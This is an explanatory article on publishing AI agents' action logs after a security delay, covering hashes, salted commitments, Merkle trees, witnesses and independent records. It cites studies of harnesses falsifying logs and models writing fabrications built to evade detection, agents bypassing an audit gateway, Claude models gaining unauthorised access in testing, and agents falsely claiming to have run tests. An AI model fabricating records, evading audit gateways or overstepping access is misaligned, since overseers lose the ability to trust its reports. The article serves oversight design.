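# Public logs of autonomous systems' actions and delayed publication for security review

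## What a public action log is and why it may appear late

A public action log is a record of what an autonomous system did, with one entry for each action, that anyone can read. An autonomous system here means software that carries out a task without a person approving every step, such as an AI agent that edits files, runs commands or fills in web forms. The organisation that runs the system, its operator, may publish the log but hold back the details of each entry for days or months, because details of recent work can help someone plan an attack.

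For example, at 02:14 on 3 March, a public agency's maintenance agent turns off an outdated encryption protocol on the server that receives permit applications. The server had been accepting that protocol alongside the current one. The log records the time, the server, the setting's old and new values, and the maintenance ticket for the change. The entry becomes public 30 days later, on 2 April.

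The agency used as an example from here on is hypothetical, and so are its figures. Its agent takes 40,000 logged actions a month, and the agency publishes each log entry after 30 days. It therefore publishes about 1,300 entries a day, and at any time about 40,000 entries are not yet public.

### Who can see what, and when

Four parties have a part in this. The system acts. The operator, here the agency, runs the system and keeps the log. An auditor is an outside body that the operator allows to read entries early, under a promise of confidentiality. Everybody else is the public. For the entry of 3 March their positions look like this (the "fingerprint" is a short code computed from the entry, explained further on):

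| | Day 0 (3 March) | Day 1 (4 March) | Day 30 (2 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The command, its result and the ticket | Whatever the operator lets it read back | Whatever the operator lets it read back |
| Operator | The full entry | The full entry | The full entry and the outcome of the security review |
| Auditor | Nothing | The fingerprint, and the entry itself on request | The released entry, to compare with the original |
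| Public | Nothing | The existence of an entry, its fingerprint and its release date | The entry, less any part the agency has removed |

"The public" includes people with very different interests, such as an attacker and an applicant who finds on 4 March that the permit form no longer opens on a ten-year-old phone. The agency cannot tell them apart and must show both the same page. The applicant may well be the worse off of the two. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an operator can hold a complete technical trace of an action while the person it affected has no notice of it, no identifier to quote and no way to seek a correction.

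### Three records that people confuse with it

Most logs of autonomous systems are internal monitoring logs, which engineers use to find faults and regulators can sometimes demand. The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 26* pages respectively. Neither duty includes showing the logs to the public, and neither applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems on the Act's main list of sensitive uses. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a survey of how developers and governments manage the risks of AI agents, see regulators converging on logs that are automatic, reveal tampering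 and let an investigator reconstruct a chain of decisions. They also cite a proposal by OpenAI to give each user a ledger of what the agent did on that user's behalf.

A periodic transparency report gives totals. The difference from an action log is easiest to see where the same companies must produce both, as large online platforms must under the EU's Digital Services Act. For every decision to remove or restrict a user's content, a platform files a statement of reasons in a public database; at intervals it also publishes a report with aggregate figures. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, set the two side by side for eight platforms over the second half of 2025, a period with 630 million individual statements. For actions that the platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, the two counts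 should have agreed. Facebook's were close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in the report. LinkedIn's report gave 4.01 million and the database held 0.15 million; YouTube, leaving advertisements aside, had 29.95 million against 0.17 million. Nobody could have noticed this from the reports alone. (California's law on frontier AI developers uses "transparency report" for something else again, a document about a new model's intended uses and assessed risks which the developer publishes at release.)

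A public action log lets readers choose which actions to examine, while an incident report covers the events that somebody judged worth reporting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which one of the AI company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during testing. The review behind the report covered more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The report gives readers detailed information about the three cases, but they have to trust the company's judgement about the rest.

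### What publication is for

One purpose is to let people contest what a system did to them. The demand is real. Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act in its first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But those appeals ran through the platforms' own complaint systems. The public database contributed little to them and could hardly have done more, since its entries carry no personal information and cannot be traced to a particular post or user. A log supplies evidence for a complaint; the notice and the complaints office have to come from somewhere else, and they often seem to be missing. Of 63 public papers and documents on AI agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described a trace of the agent's actions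 and one clearly described a way to challenge them. (The count concerns what the documents disclose. The systems themselves may have more.)

Publication is better for letting outsiders find patterns. Trujillo and colleagues noticed that X reported making practically all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which they call implausible and which no single entry would have revealed. Where there is no log, outsiders have to work from traces that agents leave on other people's websites. In October 2026, Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on AI agents' activity on the public internet, described what looked like agents searching five archives of historical newspapers and listed both the model and the operator as unknown.

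Knowing that strangers will read the log may also improve how the operator writes and behaves, but this effect should not be relied on too heavily. X knew that its database entries were public, yet Trujillo and colleagues gave them the lowest possible score for timeliness, consistency and completeness, while rating its periodic reports among the best of the eight.

All of this conflicts with operational security, which means keeping from an adversary the details of current work that would help an attack. The entry of 3 March shows that the permit server accepted a weak protocol until that night. It also suggests that the agent is working its way through the agency's servers, and that the next one on the list may still accept the protocol. Forty thousand such entries a month show what software the agency runs and in what order it gets repaired. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google warns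 that logs are themselves a target because they can contain sensitive parameters and users' inputs. The case for delay is that most of these facts lose their value to an attacker once the agent has finished with every server, while the applicant with the old phone still wants to know what happened.

### At once, late or never

An operator can publish at once, publish late or never publish.

The EU's moderation database is a very large publish-at-once log. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* page lists 3.8 billion statements over 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions, and describes the tracking as almost real-time. In practice, the delay between decision and filing depends on the platform. Trujillo and colleagues found practically none at LinkedIn, a median of 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

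Internal logs are usually never published, and the law sometimes requires this for more serious matters. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer of frontier AI models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The report is exempt from the state's public records act. From 2027, anonymised and aggregated information is released in a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor.

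Late publication falls between these and can become either. X's median delay of 30.9 days is close to the invented agency's 30, but only the agency's delay is predictable. X was late under a rule requiring filing "without undue delay", and nobody reading the database in August could have known which decisions were missing or when they would appear. The agency announces its delay in advance and applies it to every entry.

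The American courts provide a well-documented example of temporary secrecy becoming permanent. Federal judges who approve electronic surveillance often seal the order for a time, so that the target does not find out and change behaviour. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) draws on the account of one such judge, Stephen Smith, who found that courts forget many of these orders and that temporary seals become permanent. This can happen without anyone intending to keep the orders hidden. To read one, a member of the public would have to discover that the order existed, confirm that its seal had expired and then ask the right courthouse for it.

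A delay preserves accountability only if the public knows, while it lasts, that the operator is withholding something, when it will appear, and that nobody has altered it. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order, which would show that the order exists and how long it will stay sealed. Frankle and colleagues would let a cautious court reduce the sheet to just the date the seal expires. California's law goes part of the way for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer who removes a passage for security reasons must describe and justify the removal, as far as security permits, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, but the law sets no date for its release and gives them no way to check that the developer's copy is unaltered.

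### Hashes and commitments

That last check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changed data give a different one.

A toy version numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, and adds up the results. The word OFF gives 15×1 + 6×2 + 6×3 = 45, and the word ON gives 15×1 + 14×2 = 43. Suppose the agency publishes only "45" on 4 March. When it releases the word OFF on 2 April, anyone can redo the sum. If the agency had changed the record to ON in the meantime, the sum would be 43, which wouldn't match the published number.

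The toy hash function is too weak for real use because TEE also gives 45, and a dishonest agency could search for a convenient substitute with the same hash. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash or to recover the input from its hash. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital H, into one that begins 185f8db3.

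A commitment is a hash that the operator publishes before the content. For example, the operator computes c = H(m) from the entry m, then publishes c on day 1 and m on day 30. Any reader can then check that H(m) equals c. Frankle and colleagues say that a commitment must be binding, so that the operator cannot later pass off different content as the original, and hiding, so that c reveals nothing about m. A bare hash does not hide the content when it is easy to guess. If a setting can only be ON or OFF, an attacker can hash both words and see which one matches. Operators therefore mix in a random value, called a salt, before hashing.

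Commitments of this kind are already in use. The fullest example is a public ledger where Anthropic (2026) posts the hash and date of each software flaw that its Claude models find. Anthropic adds the details only after the software's maintainers have had time to fix the flaw.

### From action to audit

The agency's entry passes through five stages: record, commit, review, release and audit.

The change is recorded at 02:14 on 3 March, when it takes place. The next day, the agency commits to the previous day's roughly 1,300 entries by computing a hash for each and publishing the result with a release date. A structure called a Merkle tree lets one top hash represent the whole batch.

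Review comes next, at some point before day 30. A reviewer reads the entry for anything that would still help an attacker. If another server has yet to get the same change, the reviewer may remove a field or ask for more time. The order of these two stages matters a good deal. If review came before the commitment, a reviewer could soften an embarrassing entry and the agency would then commit to the softened version, with no trace outside the building. With the commitment made first, a removal has to be an open one. (It also upsets the check, since an entry with a gap in it no longer produces the published hash, unless the agency has hashed the fields separately.)

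On 2 April the agency releases the entry, and any reader can compare it with the hash from 4 March. Few readers will do this, but for most entries the check matters because someone could make it, even if no one does.

Audit comes last in the list, though an auditor may begin on day 1, while the entry is still secret. The auditor's main job is to check that the log is true and complete, which a hash cannot do. A commitment shows only that the agency has not changed what it wrote, and if the agent did something that never reached the log, there is nothing to hash. Frankle and colleagues concede that in their own design, too, technology alone cannot ensure that logged events match real ones. Their partial remedy is to have both sides of a transaction keep records, so that a police agency which asks a company for data knows that the company has logged the request too. This fails if the two collude.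 For the invented agency, the nearest equivalent is the permit server's own history of configuration changes, if it is stored where neither the agent nor the keepers of the log can edit it.

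## What each log entry records and who writes it

The permit server's history is useful as a check only if the log entry contains something to compare with it. That depends on which fields the entry has and which program fills them in.

### The entry of 3 March

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that the software around the model offers it, such as one that reads a file or one that changes a setting. Each use of a tool is a tool call. For the call that turned off the old protocol, the agency's entry could look like this:

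| Field | Value | What a reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 3 March, no. 121 | Any sign of a gap in the sequence |
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC | The means to find the same event in the server's history |
| System and model version | Maintenance agent 3.2; model release of 10 February | A way to pick out other actions to recheck if this version proves faulty |
| Request | Ticket 5127, from the security team | Whether somebody asked for the change or the agent improvised |
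| Tool called | Change a server setting | The kind of action |
| Arguments | Server: permit-01. Setting: old protocol. From ON to OFF | What the action did |
| Permission | Grant 88, which the duty administrator approved on 2 March | Whether the agent was allowed to do it |
| Result | Success; the server confirmed OFF at 02:14:09 | Whether the change took effect |
| Written by | The gateway | How far to believe the other fields |

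The gateway is a program that every command from the agent must pass through on its way to a server.

The applicant with the old phone most needs the log to record each action's arguments, the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Current proposals for standard log formats are weak on this field. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines AIMS, a draft on identity and permissions for AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. AIMS lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, which include the action requested but not its arguments. With only those fields, the agency could log the same entry, "change a server setting, success", whether the agent had switched the old protocol off or on.

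*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, records the arguments only as a hash. Someone who already has the arguments can check them against the hash, but the log doesn't reveal them to anyone else. The draft requires the agent's software version but makes the model's identity optional. That seems the wrong way round for an agent whose behaviour can change when its supplier updates the model.

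Sharif's draft sets out more carefully when the record should be written. If an operator logs a refusal only after the event, the entry is poor evidence that anything stopped the action. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the draft therefore calls for two records of any action that changes something outside the agent, one before it with the authorisation and one after it with the outcome. If the agency logged only afterwards, a crash at 02:14:08 would also leave a changed server with no entry. Logging only beforehand would give it an entry for a change that may have failed. The agency can publish both records under one number.

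The permission field cites the grant by number because printing the grant's text could create a security risk. If grant 88 names the fourteen servers on which the agent may change this setting, its text would give an attacker a list of servers still to be repaired.

### Which actions get an entry

The agency could log every tool call, or only the calls with an effect outside the agent, such as a changed setting or a sent message. The shorter log is easier to read and leaves less to review before release, but it would miss cases where the agent only read something it shouldn't have. Liu, Guo and colleagues, in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, point out that an agent can return a correct and harmless answer after opening resources it had no permission to open, and that checks on the final answer cannot detect this. If the agency's agent had searched applicants' files for a password before it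 reached the permit server, the shorter log would have shown only the changed setting.

The agency is therefore better off logging every call, including reads and refused attempts, because readers can filter out 30,000 status checks but can't recover a call that nobody recorded.

It is harder to decide whether to log reasoning text, the working notes that many models produce before they act. It can show that an agent misread its ticket, but it also repeats whatever the agent has just read, including passwords and personal details. Readers also give it too much weight, even though an agent can say it ran the tests when it didn't. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models read records of coding agents' runs and cite passages to support their answers. Compared with a mechanical check, the models overstated the share of their citations that rested on something other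 than the agent's own words by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points.

In Sharif's draft, the log stores a hash of the reasoning but not the text. This is a sensible compromise for a public log, provided the operator keeps the text. An auditor can then ask for the text and use the hash to check that nobody has rewritten it.

### Keeping sensitive values out of a permanent record

Designers deliberately make audit log entries hard to delete, so any name or address recorded in them tends to stay. Removing those details as the entry is written also has a drawback, because the hash then covers a censored version of the event.

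*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a way around this, built for a system that approves or refuses agents' actions and records each decision. The method sorts every field into one of three tiers. A field that a rule may need and that identifies nobody, such as the number of attachments to an email, is recorded unchanged. A field that a rule needs but that identifies someone is recorded in reduced form. For example, the record keeps only the domain of the recipient's address, which is enough to tell whether the agent wrote to somebody outside the company. A field that no rule needs, such as the subject line, never leaves the agent's side. The software also withholds any unclassified field, so forgetting to classify a field does not disclose it. In Oswal's reference set of 19 fields, 11 are recorded unchanged, 6 in reduced form and 2 not at all.

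Before the software sorts the fields into tiers, it computes a hash of the complete values and adds it to the record. An auditor who later obtains the full values can use the hash to confirm that they match the originals, and the operator can move a field from one tier to another without invalidating old entries.

The reduced forms are easy to get wrong. An early version of Oswal's software shortened file paths by replacing any segment that looked like an identifier, such as a plain number. It left "patient-record-778812" intact because the digits were attached to words. A test that searched the whole output for the identifying value caught the leak. The software now drops the last segment of every path, so no rule can refer to a particular file name. Oswal generally advises discarding a whole component rather than trying to clean it.

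The published formula has a further weakness that Oswal does not discuss. It has no salt, so short values such as the agency's ON or OFF can be guessed. The argument hashes in Sharif's draft have the same weakness, and an operator that plans to publish either kind of hash should add a salt.

Some personal data will get into the log anyway, and someone may have a legal right to have them erased. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that encrypts the sensitive part of each entry. The hash that links the entry to its neighbours covers a digest of the content and the decision taken, but not the encrypted block. When the retention period ends, the gateway empties the block, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the erasure as a new event. The chain of hashes still verifies because nothing it covers has changed. Sharif's draft instead replaces the entry with a stub. The next entry's hash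 then no longer matches, so the stub has to carry the original hash and the checking software has to accept the break. Both methods leave the erasure visible, which matters because an operator could erase an embarrassing value as easily as a private one.

Neither method helps much after publication. From 2 April the agency can empty its own copy of the entry, but not the copies other people have downloaded, so personal data have to be removed before release.

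When minimisation keeps some values on the agent's side, only that side can compute their hash, so the record-keeper has to trust the hash it is given. Oswal's rule is that each fact should come from "the party that cannot lie about it undetectably". The customer who runs the agent supplies the hash, and can recompute it from its own copies. The server defines which fields an action has, because a false definition in a permanent record would look exactly like a true one. Oswal concedes that the agent's side could still hash values it never used. The design runs only in a few private pilots, so there is little evidence yet of how operators would handle it.

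### A log can verify and still be incomplete

Cryptography is good at ensuring a log's integrity (nobody has changed or removed its entries) but does very little to ensure that the log is complete, with an entry for every action in scope.

If the agent also deletes a backup at 02:20 with a command that the logging software does not cover, the log will not record the deletion. The agency can still sign the day's entries and link them in a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, and every signature and link will be valid.

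Dai and colleagues tried this on aider, an open-source coding assistant. Like other agents, it has a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and records the run. The researchers added a hash chain to that record, then made the harness falsify it during the run. The harness left out the model's first reply in 14 runs and, in 14 others, added a paragraph the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

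The researchers detected all 28 by comparing the harness's record with a second log, which a separate process kept outside the harness. The second log recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs started and the files changed. Anything that appeared only in this log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been fabricated.

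The hash chain's failure was predictable from how hash chains work. The outside log's success is more informative, although the test was easy because it used one harness, tasks of at most seven minutes, and falsehoods that the researchers had planted themselves. They then ran harder tests. In one, with the comparison rules fixed in advance and three harnesses running another company's model, the method caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In another, they gave a model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that would evade detection. The method caught all 65 fabrications that used new text, but it missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record until the researchers changed one line of the check.

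Records can be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, it dropped calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, yet the saved records look orderly. Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

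An outside log of model traffic is not enough on its own to catch false test results. In another 14 runs, the researchers' code changed any failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so that log contained the same false result. The log of programs also recorded each test's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, and these codes exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

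The main limit of this work for a public log is that it assumes whoever runs the outside log is honest. The researchers could partly check this because the model's provider kept its own copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched. For the agency's readers, though, the operator's honesty is what is in question, so a second log on the agency's own machines would help its engineers more than it would reassure the public.

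### One claim, three record-writers

Zhao argues that what anyone can justifiably conclude from such records depends first on how the claim is worded. The claim "Every action is logged" cannot be checked as it stands. Zhao defines a claim as auditable only if it specifies, before anyone looks at the evidence, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

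An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported if they show that the evidence covers every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The policy for these emails requires a signed-in person to approve a grant beforehand that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs each delivery with a hash that it computes itself.

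The three records agree on one email. The server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient with the same hash. That email complied, but the claim about March would be supported only if every other delivery also matched an approval in this way.

A second email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, while the server's log, complete for the period, contains no grant. The claim is contradicted, and no other record can rescue it. (The user may well have meant to send the email. The policy asked for a grant, and a confirmation that the agent itself records is not one.)

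The agent's log lists no grant for a third email, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The lost log may have recorded a grant, so reviewers cannot determine whether the email was authorized.

The last case matters most for a public log. The agent's log is signed, chained and passes verification, but it lists three emails, while the gateway's lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a colleague may have used the same account. Here too, a reader cannot tell who sent the email without another record.

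In one possible history of March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing the log or lodging its hashes with a third party does not help, because these measures cover only *a* and *b*. The general impossibility result is that no method that is always right can return "supported" if a violation could have happened without changing any record outside the audited party's control.

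This makes it easier to establish an accusation than an assurance. One authenticated email and a complete list of grants are enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires records that would have shown any violation.

The proof is correct, but its result depends mostly on the requirement that the method never be wrong. Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and the tolerance for small errors, both of which financial auditors rely on. An auditor who finds no discrepancy in a large sample has learned something, even without a proof. However, the model's assumption that operators may omit actions but never invent them is too generous, since half of Dai and colleagues' 28 cases were inventions. Zhao has not yet tried the method on real records.

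### Independent records and what they miss

The agency's version of the claim might be that its log contains every change the agent made to settings on public servers in March. The servers' own histories would then be the second record. Other kinds of action leave traces elsewhere:

| Independent record | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Recipient, time and, if set up to do so, a hash of each attachment | Messages sent by another route; who used a shared account |
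| Payment processor | Payee, amount and time | Payments through another provider; whether the bill was genuine |
| Code host | The account that uploaded a change, and its exact content | Edits that never leave the agent's machine |
| Server's configuration history | The old and new values and the login used | What the agent read before making the change |

None of these records covers actions that stay inside the agent's own machine, attempts that fail before leaving it, or what the person who approved an action understood. They also miss anything that bypasses them. Kodathala tested two agent systems with an external gateway but left their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The remedies are to switch those tools off, to put the agent on a network whose only exit is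 the gateway, and to keep passwords at the gateway so that a tool that bypasses it cannot log in anywhere.

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. The service would record the request it received, even if the agent reported sending something different. Without the shared identifier, an auditor would have to match entries by time and content, which is difficult when an agent makes several similar changes in the same second.

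When publication is delayed, the agency has to preserve the second record for at least as long as the delay, plus the time anyone needs to raise a question. If the permit server keeps its history for only 14 days, its version will be gone by the time the public reads the entry on day 30.

The second record's independence depends on who controls it. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway belongs to the same firm but is run by another department. This protects against a faulty agent or a careless team, but not against a decision by the firm's management. To protect against that, someone outside the firm must hold the record, such as the bank or the email's recipient.

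### Article 12 and the draft standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires the logs of a high-risk system to capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the period of use, the database searched, the data that matched and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it does not specify which fields to record or who must record them, and Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

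Since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, the duty has two starting dates. It starts on 2 December 2027 for the Act's main list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, reads the final text as giving public authorities until 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems already in service, unless a significant design change brings those systems under the rules sooner. A maintenance agent like the agency's might not count as high-risk.

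Formal standards could specify the details. Two of them, ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging and its European counterpart prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting approval in September 2026, according to Zhao.

The IETF drafts are at an earlier stage. Anyone can submit one, and each version expires after six months. AIMS is the furthest along, because a working group has adopted it. It requires tamper-evident records but leaves each operator to define its policies and what counts as complying with them. Sharif's draft is an individual proposal that expires on 19 February 2027. It recommends, but does not require, that something other than the agent write the records once the agent has an externally verified identity. It also still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty. The May 2026 version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft was due to expire on 19 November. Another IETF draft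 would add to AIMS a signed record that commits to the exact request before the agent sends it. This would cover the missing arguments, but only as a hash.

Zhao wants the standards to also require each operator to name a second record-writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. Until the standards do so, an agency that wants readable arguments and an independent record has to specify both itself.

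## How entries are fixed before the public can read them

The agency has to fix an entry's content for the 30 days before the public can read it. The basic tool is the commitment introduced earlier, which is weak when an attacker can guess the content.

### Why a commitment needs a salt

A ledger might publish a hash of three facts about each software flaw: the affected project, the type of flaw and its severity. With 1,000 projects, 40 types and 4 severities, there are only 1,000 × 40 × 4 = 160,000 possible entries. An attacker with a laptop can hash all of them in under a second and find the one that matches the published hash. This works equally well against SHA-256 and the SHA-3 function that Anthropic uses for its ledger, because the attacker never has to reverse the hash.

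The agency's entries are longer, but most of each one is predictable. An attacker who knows the format and suspects that the agent is working through fourteen servers has to guess the second of the day when the change happened, the server, and whether the agent turned the setting on or off. That is 86,400 × 14 × 2, or about 2.4 million combinations. The ticket and grant numbers add more, but they run in sequence, so an attacker can narrow them down.

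A salt defeats this kind of guessing. The agency draws a salt *s* of 32 random bytes for the entry *m* and publishes c = H(s, m). On 2 April it releases both *s* and *m*, and readers check that they produce c. Until then, an attacker would have to guess the salt as well as the entry, and the salt has 2^256 possible values.

Each entry needs its own salt, because a shared one would become public with the first release and expose every entry still withheld. The agency also has to keep the salts as carefully as the entries. Valsorda makes a similar point in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* about a public directory of encryption keys whose log contains only hashes of the keys. The software must save each key before it logs the hash, because outsiders can't tell an operator who has lost the original from one who refuses to show it.

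Random salts don't suit a value that people need to look up. Valsorda's directory lists people by email address. Anyone could match a plain hash to an address by guessing, but with a random salt nobody could find an entry. The directory therefore uses a verifiable random function, a keyed hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. The agency could use one to let readers follow a server through the log without learning its name. However, the server would get the same value every time, so the public would see how often the agent works on it.

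### Hash chains, and how an operator can rewrite one

Separate commitments reveal nothing about gaps. If the agency quietly takes one hash off its website, the other 39,999 still verify. A hash chain ties them together:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), c(i))

Here c(i) is the commitment to entry i, and h(i) is the link that the agency publishes with it. The agency builds the chain from the commitments, so the public can check it while the entries are still secret. If the agency changes entry 121, c(121) changes, and so does every link from h(121) to the newest one. The newest link is the head of the chain, so anyone who has written down the head will notice the change.

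However, the agency could still recalculate all the links. Computing forty thousand hashes takes a fraction of a second, and the new chain would pass verification. Kodathala concedes that if someone with full access rewrites the entire database of the gateway described earlier, the change is detectable only if the head of the chain is also stored externally. The agency therefore has to publish the head, and somebody else has to keep a copy.

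A chain is also an inefficient way to check one entry. To trace the entry of 3 March to the head published on 2 April, the applicant with the old phone needs every commitment in between, about 1.3 megabytes of hashes. That is manageable for a month, but ten years of the log would take about 150 megabytes.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Suppose the log has eight entries with the commitments c1 to c8. The agency hashes the commitments in neighbouring pairs to get n12, n34, n56 and n78. It then hashes these in pairs to get n1234 and n5678, and hashes those two together to get the top hash.

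To check entry 3, a reader needs the entry, its salt and three hashes from the agency: c4, n12 and n5678. The reader then works upwards:

- c3 = H(salt, entry 3)
- n34 = H(c3, c4)
- n1234 = H(n12, n34)
- top hash = H(n1234, n5678)

If the last result equals the top hash that the agency published on 4 March, entry 3 was in the tree on that date. Changing one character of the entry would change c3 and every result after it. The proof reveals nothing about the neighbouring entry, because c4 is a salted hash.

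Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The agency's monthly log has 40,000 entries, which is between 2^15 (32,768) and 2^16 (65,536), so a proof for one entry needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes each. Real designs also include a 0 byte before the data when hashing an entry and a 1 byte when hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

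### Checkpoints and consistency

The agency signs and dates each top hash and the number of entries it covers, which together form a checkpoint. A short proof can show that a later checkpoint adds entries to an earlier one without changing the older entries.

Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. The agency supplies n1234, n56 and n78. From these, a reader can calculate both top hashes:

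- Monday: H(n1234, n56)
- Tuesday: H(n1234, H(n56, n78))

Both calculations use the same n1234 and n56, which cover the first six entries. If the agency had removed entry 2 on Monday night, no single value of n1234 would fit both checkpoints. As the log gets longer, this proof grows as slowly as the proof for a single entry. About 20 hashes are enough for the 480,000 entries in a year of the agency's log.

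### Split views, witnesses and timestamps

The agency could still keep two logs, showing the applicant one that includes the change to the permit server and showing a newspaper another that omits it. Each log would grow consistently and pass every check described so far. This attack is called a split view. A reader who checks that a log only grows compares it only with their own earlier copies, so readers can detect the attack only by comparing their copies with each other.

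A witness is an outside party that compares checkpoints on everyone's behalf. The agency sends the witness each new checkpoint, with a proof that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed. The witness signs the new checkpoint only if the proof holds. It needs to store only one checkpoint per log, and Valsorda describes a network of public witnesses that is cheap enough to run free of charge.

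One witness is enough to show that a log only grows, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, but exposing split views takes several. Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three named witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints would need four signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness will not do. But Geomys runs both the directory and one of the witnesses, so in principle it could sign both versions and show a different one to each of the other two witnesses. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but the agency should count only witnesses it doesn't control.

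If readers accept fewer signatures, the people monitoring the log must see more of them. Valsorda notes that if any 3 signatures out of 10 are enough for readers, monitors must see at least 8 to guarantee that the two sets overlap. Independent witnesses may also be scarce. Transparency.dev counted 15 special-purpose witness devices held by trusted custodians, but Google's TrustFabric team operated the whole network.

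The agency could hide recent entries by giving a reader an old but valid checkpoint. Witnesses date their signatures so that readers can detect this. The first version of Valsorda's directory was vulnerable to the same problem, and 15 lines of code fixed it by checking the dates.

Since witnesses check only hashes, an operator can publish a consistent log and then refuse to hand over some entries. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) discusses this attack in logs of digital certificates, where the remedy is a mirror, an outside party that signs a checkpoint only after it has obtained every entry. During the first 30 days, a public mirror of the agency's log could copy only the commitments. If an auditor held copies of the entries themselves, the agency could not claim on 2 April that it had lost one.

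An outside timestamping service signs a hash and its arrival time, so the agency cannot write a substitute log in late March and pass it off as the log of 4 March. But the service doesn't compare hashes, so it would stamp two conflicting checkpoints on the same day. To expose a split view, the hashes have to go on a single list that everybody reads.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain as that list. The system posts one hash for each batch of entries. If the operator later posts a different hash for the same batch, both stay visible and the second is evidence of misconduct. At the paper's assumed fees, a daily posting would cost the agency about 7 cents a month on a low-cost secondary network and about $200 a month on the main Ethereum chain.

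None of this protects an entry before its first checkpoint. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) is a design for a gateway that checks agents' actions against signed permissions. Racioppi admits that an operator can suppress a record before the outside timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signature. The agency commits once a day, so it has until 4 March to rewrite its record of what happened at 02:14 on 3 March. It could commit every hour, but the public could then tell from the size of the log how busy the agent was in each hour.

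### Certificate Transparency

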